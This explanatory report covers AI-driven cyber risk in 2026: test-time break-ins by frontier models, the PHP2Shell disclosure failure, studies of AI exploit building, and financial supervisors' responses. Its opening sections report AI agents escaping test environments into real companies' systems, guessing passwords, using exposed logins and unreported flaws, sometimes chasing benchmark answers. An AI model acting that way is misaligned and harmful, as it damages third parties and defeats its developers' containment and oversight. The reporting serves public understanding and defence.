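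OpenAI normally uses AI to monitor much of what its models write as they reason, but it had not done so in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The models were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of building exploits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but believed that the marking system would also check their method. The marking system didn't check it, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

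Hugging Face couldn't have prevented the attack by installing updates, because the models used flaws that nobody had yet reported. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement and later updates that the main model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. In the same incident, models also used publicly exposed login details to enter accounts on four other services.

### Meta, Google and a shared testing company

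Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. It was the third such disclosure in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. Meta denied that the model had escaped from an isolated environment or carried out a sophisticated attack.

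Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, but this became public only in September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords until it got into one company's system. For the other two, it found login details in a public repository. Google's Heather Adkins said the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information.

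Irregular was running the tests in both cases, as TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* confirms for Meta. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, around the time Anthropic reported its own cases to Irregular. Google therefore could not have warned its victims for about two months, because it did not know about the break-ins itself. Irregular was a shared supplier to the AI industry, and its mistake affected three of the largest developers.

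### An attack with no preparation time

The open-weight lag gives defenders no time to prepare for a model that does damage during testing, because they face its capabilities before any release.

In the earlier formula, this sets the lag, L, to zero, so exposure is d + R. The bank's website would be exposed for five weeks instead of none, and the hospital scanner for 54 weeks instead of 34. This is a good reason not to treat the lag as a guaranteed period of safety.

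But each of those extra weeks is much less dangerous than a week after publication, when any criminal can download the model. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs probably had no working internet connection, so the rate among runs that had one must be higher.

Most of the victims also didn't need advance warning of a new capability. Models got into several of them using weak passwords or login details that anyone could find. An institution can fix those weaknesses without knowing anything about the latest model. Hugging Face is the exception, and noticing the intruder quickly helped it.

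None of the victims whose business is known was a bank, hospital or utility. But the models chose their targets almost at random, so a small hospital can't rely on being too small to interest a criminal. One company was attacked because of its name, and another because its internet address was near that of a practice target.

### No model was loose

Nobody stole or copied a model in any of the disclosed cases. The developers kept control of the weights and could end the tests. The incidents are therefore evidence that a model can accidentally break into outside companies while running on its developer's systems, but they don't show that it can spread from one computer to another. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to copy themselves or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

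The incidents are also weak evidence of how the same models behave for ordinary customers. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its first three cases.

OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable ability soon, including open ones that users can run without such protections. A similar accident could then begin on the computers of any company that gives an AI agent a badly designed task. Most of this summer's victims seem to have learned of the break-in only because a developer or its testing partner searched its records. With a downloaded model, there might be no such records, or nobody willing to search them.

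### Inquiries in the United States and Europe

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an investigation in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power fits the incidents awkwardly because the companies the models broke into were not necessarily the developers' customers.

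Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

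The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts such tests beyond its reach. However, the exclusion doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks arising from their development as well as their use.

A test in which a model breaks into real companies' systems certainly has real-world effects. But a developer could argue that the phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that these testers thought their models were contained. The Commission probably has a stronger case over Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sells, than over the internal OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because the OpenAI model never went on the market. If the exemption covers that model, the Act would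 not apply to the kind of test that gives outside institutions the least warning.

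## The software emergency of October 2026

The testing accidents of the summer each affected a few organisations, but in October 2026 two flaws in the programming language PHP exposed millions of servers at once. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). An attacker who exploited the flaws could run code on a website's server without logging in, then steal its data or take it over. Security researchers using AI models had worked out in August how dangerous the flaws were, and PHP's developers were preparing an orderly repair. The news leaked two days before the planned date, and for most of a day the danger was widely known while almost nobody could install a fix.

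### A flaw that looked harmless in 2024

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody could find a way to exploit the flaw. The security team considered several repairs, but each would have broken existing websites, created new ways to crash servers or required changes to many add-ons written by other developers. The team worked by consensus, couldn't agree, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay a "structural failure".

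Researchers using AI found the attack that people had missed. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an outsider could use the flaw to take over a server. Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) identifies the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Foundation made the repair its top priority, but it still took ten weeks.

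Maintainers always have to put some flaws aside, and in 2024 it was reasonable to put aside one that nobody could exploit. Doing so is riskier now because, as Silcock points out, AI models are very good at turning a vague theoretical weakness into a working attack. Other projects probably have similar flaws on old lists, but finding time to go back to them is hard. Since 1 July, PHP's security team had published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

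### How coordinated disclosure works and where it failed

The purpose of coordinated disclosure is to get a repair to users before attackers learn about the flaw. It usually has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers.
2. The maintainers confirm it, then write and test a repair.
3. They give the repair to distributors, the companies that package the software for others. The distributors promise to keep it secret until an agreed date, an arrangement called an embargo.
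4. On that date, the maintainers and distributors publish the repair together.
5. Users install it.

PHP's process had already failed once at the second step, when the team couldn't agree on a repair. In October the embargo failed too. PHP's developers had chosen to end it on Thursday 22 October, but the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes a forum post that gave the date and a severity score but not how the flaws worked. Its writer admitted having no evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the writer hadn't known about any embargo. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the information was real.

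At 19:33 UTC, PHP announced that it would publish the repair at 14:00 the next day because the packages weren't ready yet. Meanwhile, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it, and that the PHP Foundation thinks they helped other people develop attacks. Then, about six hours before the release, the distributor Chainguard published software that contained the repair.

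Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified releasing the fix early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (ericlbarnes, 2026), published on the website PHP News, replied that those reports don't hold up. The Foundation's objection is stronger because it applies even if attacks had begun. The early release protected Chainguard's customers, but it let attackers study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. PHP had also said it would publish sooner if it saw evidence of attacks, so a company with such evidence could have helped all users by sharing it with PHP.

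Those six hours probably did less harm than the 17 hours before them, when institutions knew about the flaws but had no fix to install. They could either switch off their websites or leave them running and hope nobody worked out the attack overnight.

### Why a published repair helps attackers

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a repair fixes. Developing an exploit from that comparison used to be slow. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that it took a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws.

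In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI shortens this work. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but some users haven't repaired.) They showed six Claude models 18 repairs to the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. The models saw the code change, the flaw's severity rating, and the browser component before and after the repair, but had no internet access. To show that they had found the right flaw, the models first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one. They then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a file no website should be able to reach.

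Claude Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws and a working exploit for eight. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes and two exploits. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The median patch gap for these flaws, counted to the release of the update, was 19 days. This is quick by industry standards, and Firefox updates itself automatically, so attackers have longer to exploit flaws in most other software.

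Microsoft keeps the Windows source code secret, but Mythos Preview still built eight exploits from 21 patches to the core of the operating system. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost about $2,000 to build. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those 14. Institutions that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be delaying urgent ones.

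The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's other protections. Xiao and colleagues also turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Epoch AI's Firefox work with GLM-5.3 was closer to real conditions because it targeted the complete browser and used an open-weight model, so no provider's safeguards interfered. Ament and colleagues gave the model up to 48 hours per release, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

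The cost of about $1,000 per release applies only to someone who already has the tools. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Well-designed software can therefore still withstand this kind of attack, at least from GLM-5.3.

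Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep repairs private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. PHP's developers tried to keep theirs private, which is difficult when many distributors need a copy. The advice also doesn't address the delay between a repair's release and its installation. Monthly updates were tolerable when an exploit took a month to write, but a hospital that installs updates on the first Monday of each month would have installed the PHP repair on 2 November, 12 days after its publication.

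### Exposure, attempts and break-ins

Press coverage of PHP2Shell, as researchers named the pair of flaws, mixed figures for servers that might be vulnerable with reports of actual attacks. Three companies tried to count the servers:

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | PHP services reachable from the internet, 22 October | Over 41 million on affected versions, about 1 million repaired |
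| VirusTotal | Internet addresses running PHP | 5.1 million, at least 758,000 of them on versions that PHP no longer supports |
| Mallory | Machines that announce their PHP version, 20 October | About 1.5 million, 59% of them on unsupported versions |

The totals differ partly because the companies counted different things. They measure exposure, and none of them shows that anyone broke in. The share of unsupported versions is still worrying, because PHP fixed only versions 8.2 and later. Wiz believed the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, so many older versions probably have them too. Another company, Cisco Talos, estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be fixed.

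Amazon recorded the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the repair. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) adds that Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with this, although an attacker who succeeded quietly might have left no record.

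Mass attempts to exploit the flaw began shortly after PHP published the patch, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). By 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The security company Sophos announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim.

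Many attackers were using exploits that worked only in a laboratory. Real servers usually have a protection that puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory, and most public exploits couldn't get past it. But researchers at VulnCheck got past it (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Attackers were also scanning the internet for unpatched servers so they would have a list of targets ready if a better exploit appeared.

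Confirmed break-ins followed within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six by 29 October. Another company, Dream, described a campaign against firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux to take full control. They broke into a network affiliated with the US government, and Dream suspects a group linked to China. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls and reports targets in four countries. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) counts 25 servers and describes the attack as AI-assisted.

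Attackers stole scrambled passwords and the secrets used for two-step logins from a European government body. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs that an AI agent took part. Stolen login secrets can still work after the victim installs the software fix, so the body would have had to replace them as well.

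For most of the public, the main effect was that some website owners temporarily took their sites offline. Scribner counts dozens of sites and Greig hundreds. They included UK government services and Japanese banks. The disruption was real, but much smaller than the exposure figures might suggest.

Several other incidents became public in the same days, and people began calling the month "Black October". Some clearly had nothing to do with PHP2Shell. The ransomware group n0n got into more than 40 shipping companies and port authorities, probably through one South Korean software supplier (Cimpanu, 2026, *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*). It had named its victims by 12 October, before anyone outside the embargo is known to have heard about the PHP flaws. Criminals also put malicious code into a release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI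 models.

### A twelve-year-old flaw in GitLab

On the same Wednesday, administrators had to deal with a flaw in GitLab, a platform where organisations store and manage their source code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) explains that the flaw, which had just been fixed, could let an attacker run code without logging in. It had the highest possible severity score and had been in every version since 7.0, released in 2014. An intruder in GitLab could steal passwords from the code or tamper with the software an organisation builds.

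GitLab had repaired a similar flaw on 12 October, but only in recent versions. Administrators who had promptly installed that update were still vulnerable to the new flaw and had to update again nine days later. The same researcher had reported both flaws and two others within a month. Finding several flaws close together is common once somebody looks closely at a neglected part of a program, which suggests that institutions should expect repairs to come in quick succession.

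GitLab had no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, so this case counts as exposure. Only customers who ran GitLab on their own servers had to act, because the company had already fixed the service it hosts. GitLab also fixed four versions that it would normally have considered too old, while PHP's developers didn't fix their unsupported versions.

### Whether open-weight models had caused a disaster

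When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected that if such a model spread beyond its developer, attackers would find unknown flaws in almost all software and chaos would follow. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

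Lambert replied in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He thought security incidents would clearly have increased, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than jumped suddenly. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered the first open-weight model with skill comparable to Mythos's. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he could see little change.

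Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, had assessed the same model a few days earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They concluded that the model significantly increased what malicious attackers could do and was also useful to defenders. The tests measured what attackers could do in simulations, so they don't contradict Lambert's observation that little had visibly happened.

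On 30 October, after PHP2Shell and GitLab, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. He thought the problems had so far mostly affected companies that run large digital products, while public infrastructure had kept working.

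The events of October don't settle what would have happened if such a model had been released in April. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months, and Mozilla and others had repaired many flaws. An April release would have given defenders no head start. But most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software were still unrepaired in the autumn, and criminals with GLM-5.3 didn't use them to cause a disaster, which supports Lambert more than his critics.

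PHP2Shell gives some further support to his view. For about seven weeks, anyone could download GLM-5.3 while the PHP flaws were unrepaired, and there is no public record of an attack before 17 October. Perhaps GLM-5.3 couldn't find the flaws, nobody asked it to look in the right place, or somebody found them and kept quiet. The emergency began with defenders using closed models, followed by mistakes in keeping a secret. Without open-weight models, there would still have been a flaw, a leak and a rush to switch off websites. The signs of AI use in the later attacks don't show that the attackers used an open-weight model or needed one.

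Both sides' claims are hard to test. Wiblin didn't specify how much damage would count as a disaster, and Lambert admits he should have defined "fine". The number of flaws disclosed is poor evidence for either side, because it rises when defenders work harder. Better measures would be successful attacks, money lost and hours of interrupted service, with the trends compared before and after each major open-weight release.

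Suppose cyber attacks had been interrupting care at ten hospitals a month, with the number rising by one each month. Five months after a release, 15 hospitals would continue the old trend and 20 would be an acceleration. Fifty in the first month, with similar numbers afterwards, would look like a step change. Investigators would still have to check that the increase didn't come from one failed supplier, because a single intrusion can produce 40 victims without any new capability, as it did in the n0n case.

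A change in who can carry out an attack would also be good evidence. If small criminal groups began carrying out attacks that only governments had managed before, and investigators found an open-weight model on their computers, Lambert's position would be much weaker. Attacks on physical equipment, such as the one on French supermarket refrigeration the same month, are also more direct evidence than lists of flaws. If another year of increasingly capable open-weight models led only to more ransomware of the familiar kind, the predictions of disaster would look wrong.

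### What an ordinary institution needed that week

Many operators spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A hospital probably knows what its public website runs on, but is less likely to know that a supplier's staff rota system or a network device also contains PHP. The security company Huntress therefore advised operators to start by listing every installation, including those hidden inside other companies' products. Institutions can make this list before an emergency and require suppliers to say what their products contain.

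It also needed someone with the authority to switch services off. PHP had published no workaround, so before the release an institution could only take a system offline, restrict access to it or accept the risk. Suppose closing a hospital's booking website for a day costs £20,000 and a break-in would cost £2 million. Closing the website is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 1%. In hindsight, the chance for an average website was far lower, since investigators had confirmed only a few dozen compromised machines among millions. But nobody knew that on Tuesday night, and a website connected to patient records would have been a more attractive target than most.

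The decision is easier if the institution has made it in advance. Managers can agree which services may close, for how long and on whose order, so that a technician doesn't have to track down the chief executive in the middle of the night. They can also look for alternatives to closure. Huntress suggested putting systems that couldn't get the repair behind a private network or a filter that blocks suspicious requests. This might let staff keep using a rota system while preventing outsiders from reaching it.

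Finally, institutions needed staff to install the repairs. The planned release time of 14:00 UTC was mid-afternoon in Britain but 23:00 in Japan, so Japanese banks needed people at work overnight. Large institutions have such staff or can hire them. A small hospital may share one technician with several others, and that technician had to deal with PHP and GitLab on the same day. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response firms were under strain, so outside help was also scarce. If a system ran an unsupported version of PHP, the technician had to move it to a newer version, which can break old software and may take weeks. Such a system needs a replacement date and a budget before the next emergency.

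## Banks and their supervisors

When Japanese banks took websites offline in October, the disruption mainly affected their own customers. An attack on a bank threatens the wider economy when it stops other banks from working or makes those banks' customers want their money back. Financial supervisors, the public bodies that check whether banks are safe, spent much of 2026 warning that frontier models make such an attack more likely. They mostly asked banks to meet existing duties faster and more thoroughly.

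### How trouble at one bank reaches others

A fault at one supplier can disrupt many banks at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) cites estimates that this cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. The fault was accidental, but an attacker who gained control of such an update could do similar damage. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* lists the CrowdStrike failure alongside a cyber attack in February 2023 on ION, which provides derivatives clearing services to many financial firms.

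Banks also depend on one another's payments. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B £200 million this morning, and B plans to use £150 million of it to pay Bank C in the afternoon. If an attack stops A's computers, B has to borrow the money or make C wait, even though B's own security is good. If many banks wait to be paid before they pay anyone else, payments can stall across the banking system. The Bank of England's list also includes a July 2024 outage at Swift, the messaging service banks use to send payment instructions. The outage affected large payments in the UK and other countries.

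The third danger is a loss of confidence. Banks lend out most of the money they hold, so no bank could repay all its customers at once. Customers who can't see their balance don't know whether the bank has lost their money or its computers are just down, and they may start to worry about other banks too. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* describes a worst case from the UK government's register of national risks, in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and doubts about account balances could lead to widespread withdrawals.

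Most failures stay far smaller. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. The outage was not caused by an attack, but it shows that a long and expensive failure at one bank need not spread. People could use another bank, but payment and settlement systems are harder to replace, so the European Systemic Risk Board considers them particularly vulnerable.

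### What frontier models change

The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes four ways frontier models increase the risk.

The first is that attackers and defenders don't benefit equally. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, estimate that a full attack on a company network would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. The higher figures may be too high, since AISI paid only about $85 for a full run with Claude Opus. Either way, the cost is tiny compared with what a thief could take from a bank. An attacker also needs only one way in, while the bank must always protect every system. Banks outside the United States also got the restricted models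 late or not at all.

Second, people are finding flaws faster than banks can deal with them. Banks normally rank flaws by how serious they are and how likely someone is to exploit them, then fix the worst first. This works when few flaws are urgent. But if a team can fix 40 urgent flaws a month and 90 arrive, it will have a backlog of 300 after six months. Ranking also becomes less reliable, because a model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the number of critical flaws published worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They caution that such counts also depend on how much software exists and how many people are examining it.

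Third, defenders have less time. The Board warns that attackers can at times turn a patch into an exploit faster than a bank can test and install it.

The fourth is that hurried repairs can interrupt the bank's services. Skipping some tests may cause the outage the bank was trying to prevent, but running all of them gives attackers longer to exploit the flaw. Banks face a similar choice when they suspect an intruder. Software can cut off a suspicious connection at once but may stop legitimate payments, while waiting for a person to check gives the intruder more time.

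The Board expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, but says attackers have a "decisive" advantage for now. Events since its 1 June data cut-off don't support such a strong word. In early September, The Record reported that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the many newly disclosed flaws. October's PHP emergency led to only a few dozen confirmed break-ins.

The Board is more convincing on why a moderate rise in successful attacks could matter a lot. It points out that financial stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Suppose each of ten large banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in any month, independently of the others. Three or more banks would have outages in the same month about once a century. If each bank's chance tripled to 6%, this would happen about every four and a half years. A shared supplier makes overlapping outages more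 likely still, because they are no longer independent.

### A hypothetical attack on payment systems

The European Systemic Risk Board illustrates the danger with three invented scenarios, to which it assigns no probabilities. The most severe one goes as follows:

1. A hostile state obtains a working copy of a frontier model. Intelligence services expect the model to leak more widely within months, but wrongly conclude that the state will use it mainly against the defence industry, energy and water.
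2. The state's hackers use the model to find flaws in the EU's payment, clearing and settlement systems and to establish footholds there. They also prepare a disinformation campaign.
3. The operators of these systems notice some of the intrusions but miss the more sophisticated ones. They have no comparable model, and no EU-wide arrangement for telling one another what to look for.
4. The attackers realise that they can't hide the model for much longer. They bring the attack forward and use whatever footholds they have.
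5. They disrupt several systems at once, and the backup arrangements can't cope. The disinformation campaign makes the public more alarmed.
6. They leak the model to criminals and activists, who attack other financial institutions amid the confusion.

The result is severe short-term and long-term damage to the EU's financial sector.

Defenders could interrupt this sequence at several points. Better security at the AI developer might have prevented the first step, which is outside banks' control. If operators had shared what they noticed in the third step, some of them might have found the intruders before the attack. The fifth step matters most, because a working backup would reduce the crisis to a brief disruption. The scenario doesn't include the reason the backups fail or how long payments stop, so it is useful for deciding what to rehearse but not how much backup capacity to buy.

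By November, European operators could download a model about as good at attacking networks as the best closed models of June. The assumption that they would be defending themselves without a comparable model is therefore out of date. Criminals could download the model too, without needing a hostile state to leak one to them.

Payments keep working in the other two scenarios. In one, intelligence services gain lasting access to most large EU banks within three months and quietly steal information. In the second, criminals attack small banks and cryptocurrency companies, and worried customers move their money to bigger banks.

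### What supervisors asked for

On 15 May, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement to financial firms. It covers five areas:

- **Governance.** Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to direct the response. Their spending should reflect the threat, including the danger from systems that no longer receive updates, and they should consider whether they have suitable insurance.
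- **Flaws.** Firms should be able to rank and fix more flaws, more quickly, and to limit the disruption that the fixes cause.
- **Suppliers.** Firms should know which outside software and services their networks contain, including open-source software, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws in them.
- **Protection.** Firms should limit what an attacker could reach, and consider automated defences that work as fast as an attack using AI.
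- **Response and recovery.** Firms should be able to contain a disruption and restore their services quickly.

According to a footnote, the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises firms not to dismiss the statement for that reason, because supervisors will judge their controls against a more demanding threat. This seems right, since a duty to have adequate controls becomes harder to meet as attacks improve, even if its wording stays the same. Taking a month to install an urgent patch may have been adequate in 2024 but may no longer be. However, the statement sets no deadline for patching, so a bank can't tell from it how quickly it needs to patch. More detail may follow, since the Bank of England plans to consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, according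 to the industry body UK Finance (2026).

On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, released a letter that its chair, Andrew Bailey, had written to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 countries. Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. He asked firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions or shared suppliers at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his request that firms be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal". This means reinstalling everything on empty machines from trusted copies, which is necessary when nobody can be sure what an intruder has altered.

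The letter also covers dangers unrelated to hacking, such as investors borrowing more to buy shares at high prices, especially in companies connected with AI. Bailey warned that a large shock, or several together, could expose many of these weaknesses at once, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). A day-long payments outage would do more harm during a market crash, when investors who have borrowed need to move money quickly.

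Aldasoro and colleagues, who write in their own names and not for the Bank for International Settlements, add an economic reason for banks to act together. Suppose 200 small banks use the same accounting software, and a thorough search for flaws in it costs £100,000. If the search saves each bank an average of £2,000 in losses, no bank will pay for it alone, although together they would save £400,000. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore recommend coordinated searches and more information sharing. They also want exercises in which attackers get in through a supplier's software and move much faster than before.

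These are the main demands, and who would have to meet them:

| Source | Banks | Suppliers | AI developers and the governments that regulate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, with the Bank of England and Treasury | Faster repairs, stronger protection, quick recovery | Banks should monitor them | No demands |
| European Systemic Risk Board | Coordinated response, since acting alone is not enough | Part of the same response | Developers should join the response; the EU could use its AI Act |
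| Financial Stability Board | Robust response and recovery | Greater resilience | Safe and responsible release of models |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Search their own code with frontier models | Take part in planning and exercises | Access for defenders before attackers; tests of new models by operators of critical financial systems |

All four say that banks should prepare to recover from attacks as well as prevent them, and that shared suppliers are a weak point. They differ mainly in how much they ask of AI developers. According to The Record, Bailey warned that many countries still lack safeguards on the development and release of advanced models, and he wants closing those gaps to be a global priority. The UK statement leaves developers out, perhaps because financial supervisors have little power over them.

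The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission that power once a model is on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Letting payment system operators test a model before its release would be more useful, because it would give them a head start like the one Project Glasswing provides. However, each extra tester increases the risk of a leak.

### The rules that banks already follow

UK firms have to identify their important services and set a board-approved impact tolerance for each one. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience*, a joint policy paper with other UK supervisors, also covers mapping what each service depends on and testing against severe but plausible scenarios. Firms choose most of their tolerances, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets its own expectation of how quickly firms should restore payments. According to the Bank's *Financial Stability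 in Focus*, payments were the only service for which the committee had set such an expectation in 2024.

In the EU, the main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial institutions to manage the risks from their technology, report major incidents, test their defences and keep a register of their technology suppliers. If many institutions list the same company, supervisors can see that its failure would affect them all at once. The European Systemic Risk Board points out that some institutions don't have to keep a register, and that the registers may miss companies further down the supply chain. For example, a bank might list its payroll supplier without knowing which open-source programs the supplier uses.

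DORA also lets European supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly. This makes sense because a small bank has little power to make a cloud company answer questions about its security. Supervisors can inspect a supplier, make recommendations and fine it for failing to cooperate. In November 2025, they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The UK has a similar system, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical.

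The largest institutions also undergo intelligence-led attack tests. Specialists study which criminals or governments are likely to attack a particular bank, then imitate their methods on the bank's live systems, usually without warning most of its staff. This checks whether anyone notices an intruder, which a list of installed patches can't show. DORA requires the institutions that supervisors select to run these tests at least every three years. AISI has measured large improvements in models' hacking ability within a few months, so a three-year-old result is a poor guide to the current threat. Smaller, more frequent tests between the full ones would help.

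If these defences fail, the bank needs a copy of its data and another way to make payments. Banks in Sheltered Harbor, a US scheme, save an encrypted copy of customers' account data every night and keep it separate from their own networks. The copies are in a standard format, so a bank can give customers access to their money even if its main systems are down. But if an intruder has been secretly changing balances for three weeks, the last 21 copies may be wrong too. Banks therefore need to keep older copies and check their records against other sources, such as other banks' records of payments sent and received.

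The euro area's central banks have a separate system that can settle the most urgent payments between banks if the main system stops. Such backups are most useful when they don't share software with the main system, since the same flaw could otherwise disable both.

### An impact tolerance for payments

In a 2019 stress test, the Bank of England expected UK firms to complete payments by the end of the value date, the day the money was due, according to PwC's *FPC reveals operational resilience stress test details* (2019). The Bank accepted that firms would miss this deadline in the most extreme cases.

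Suppose a medium-sized bank has 300,000 payments to make every day. It normally sends 30,000 an hour from 08:00 until the payment system closes at 18:00. After an interruption, either its main system or its backup can send up to 60,000 an hour. The latest time at which it can restart is:

latest restart = closing time − payments left to send ÷ payments per hour

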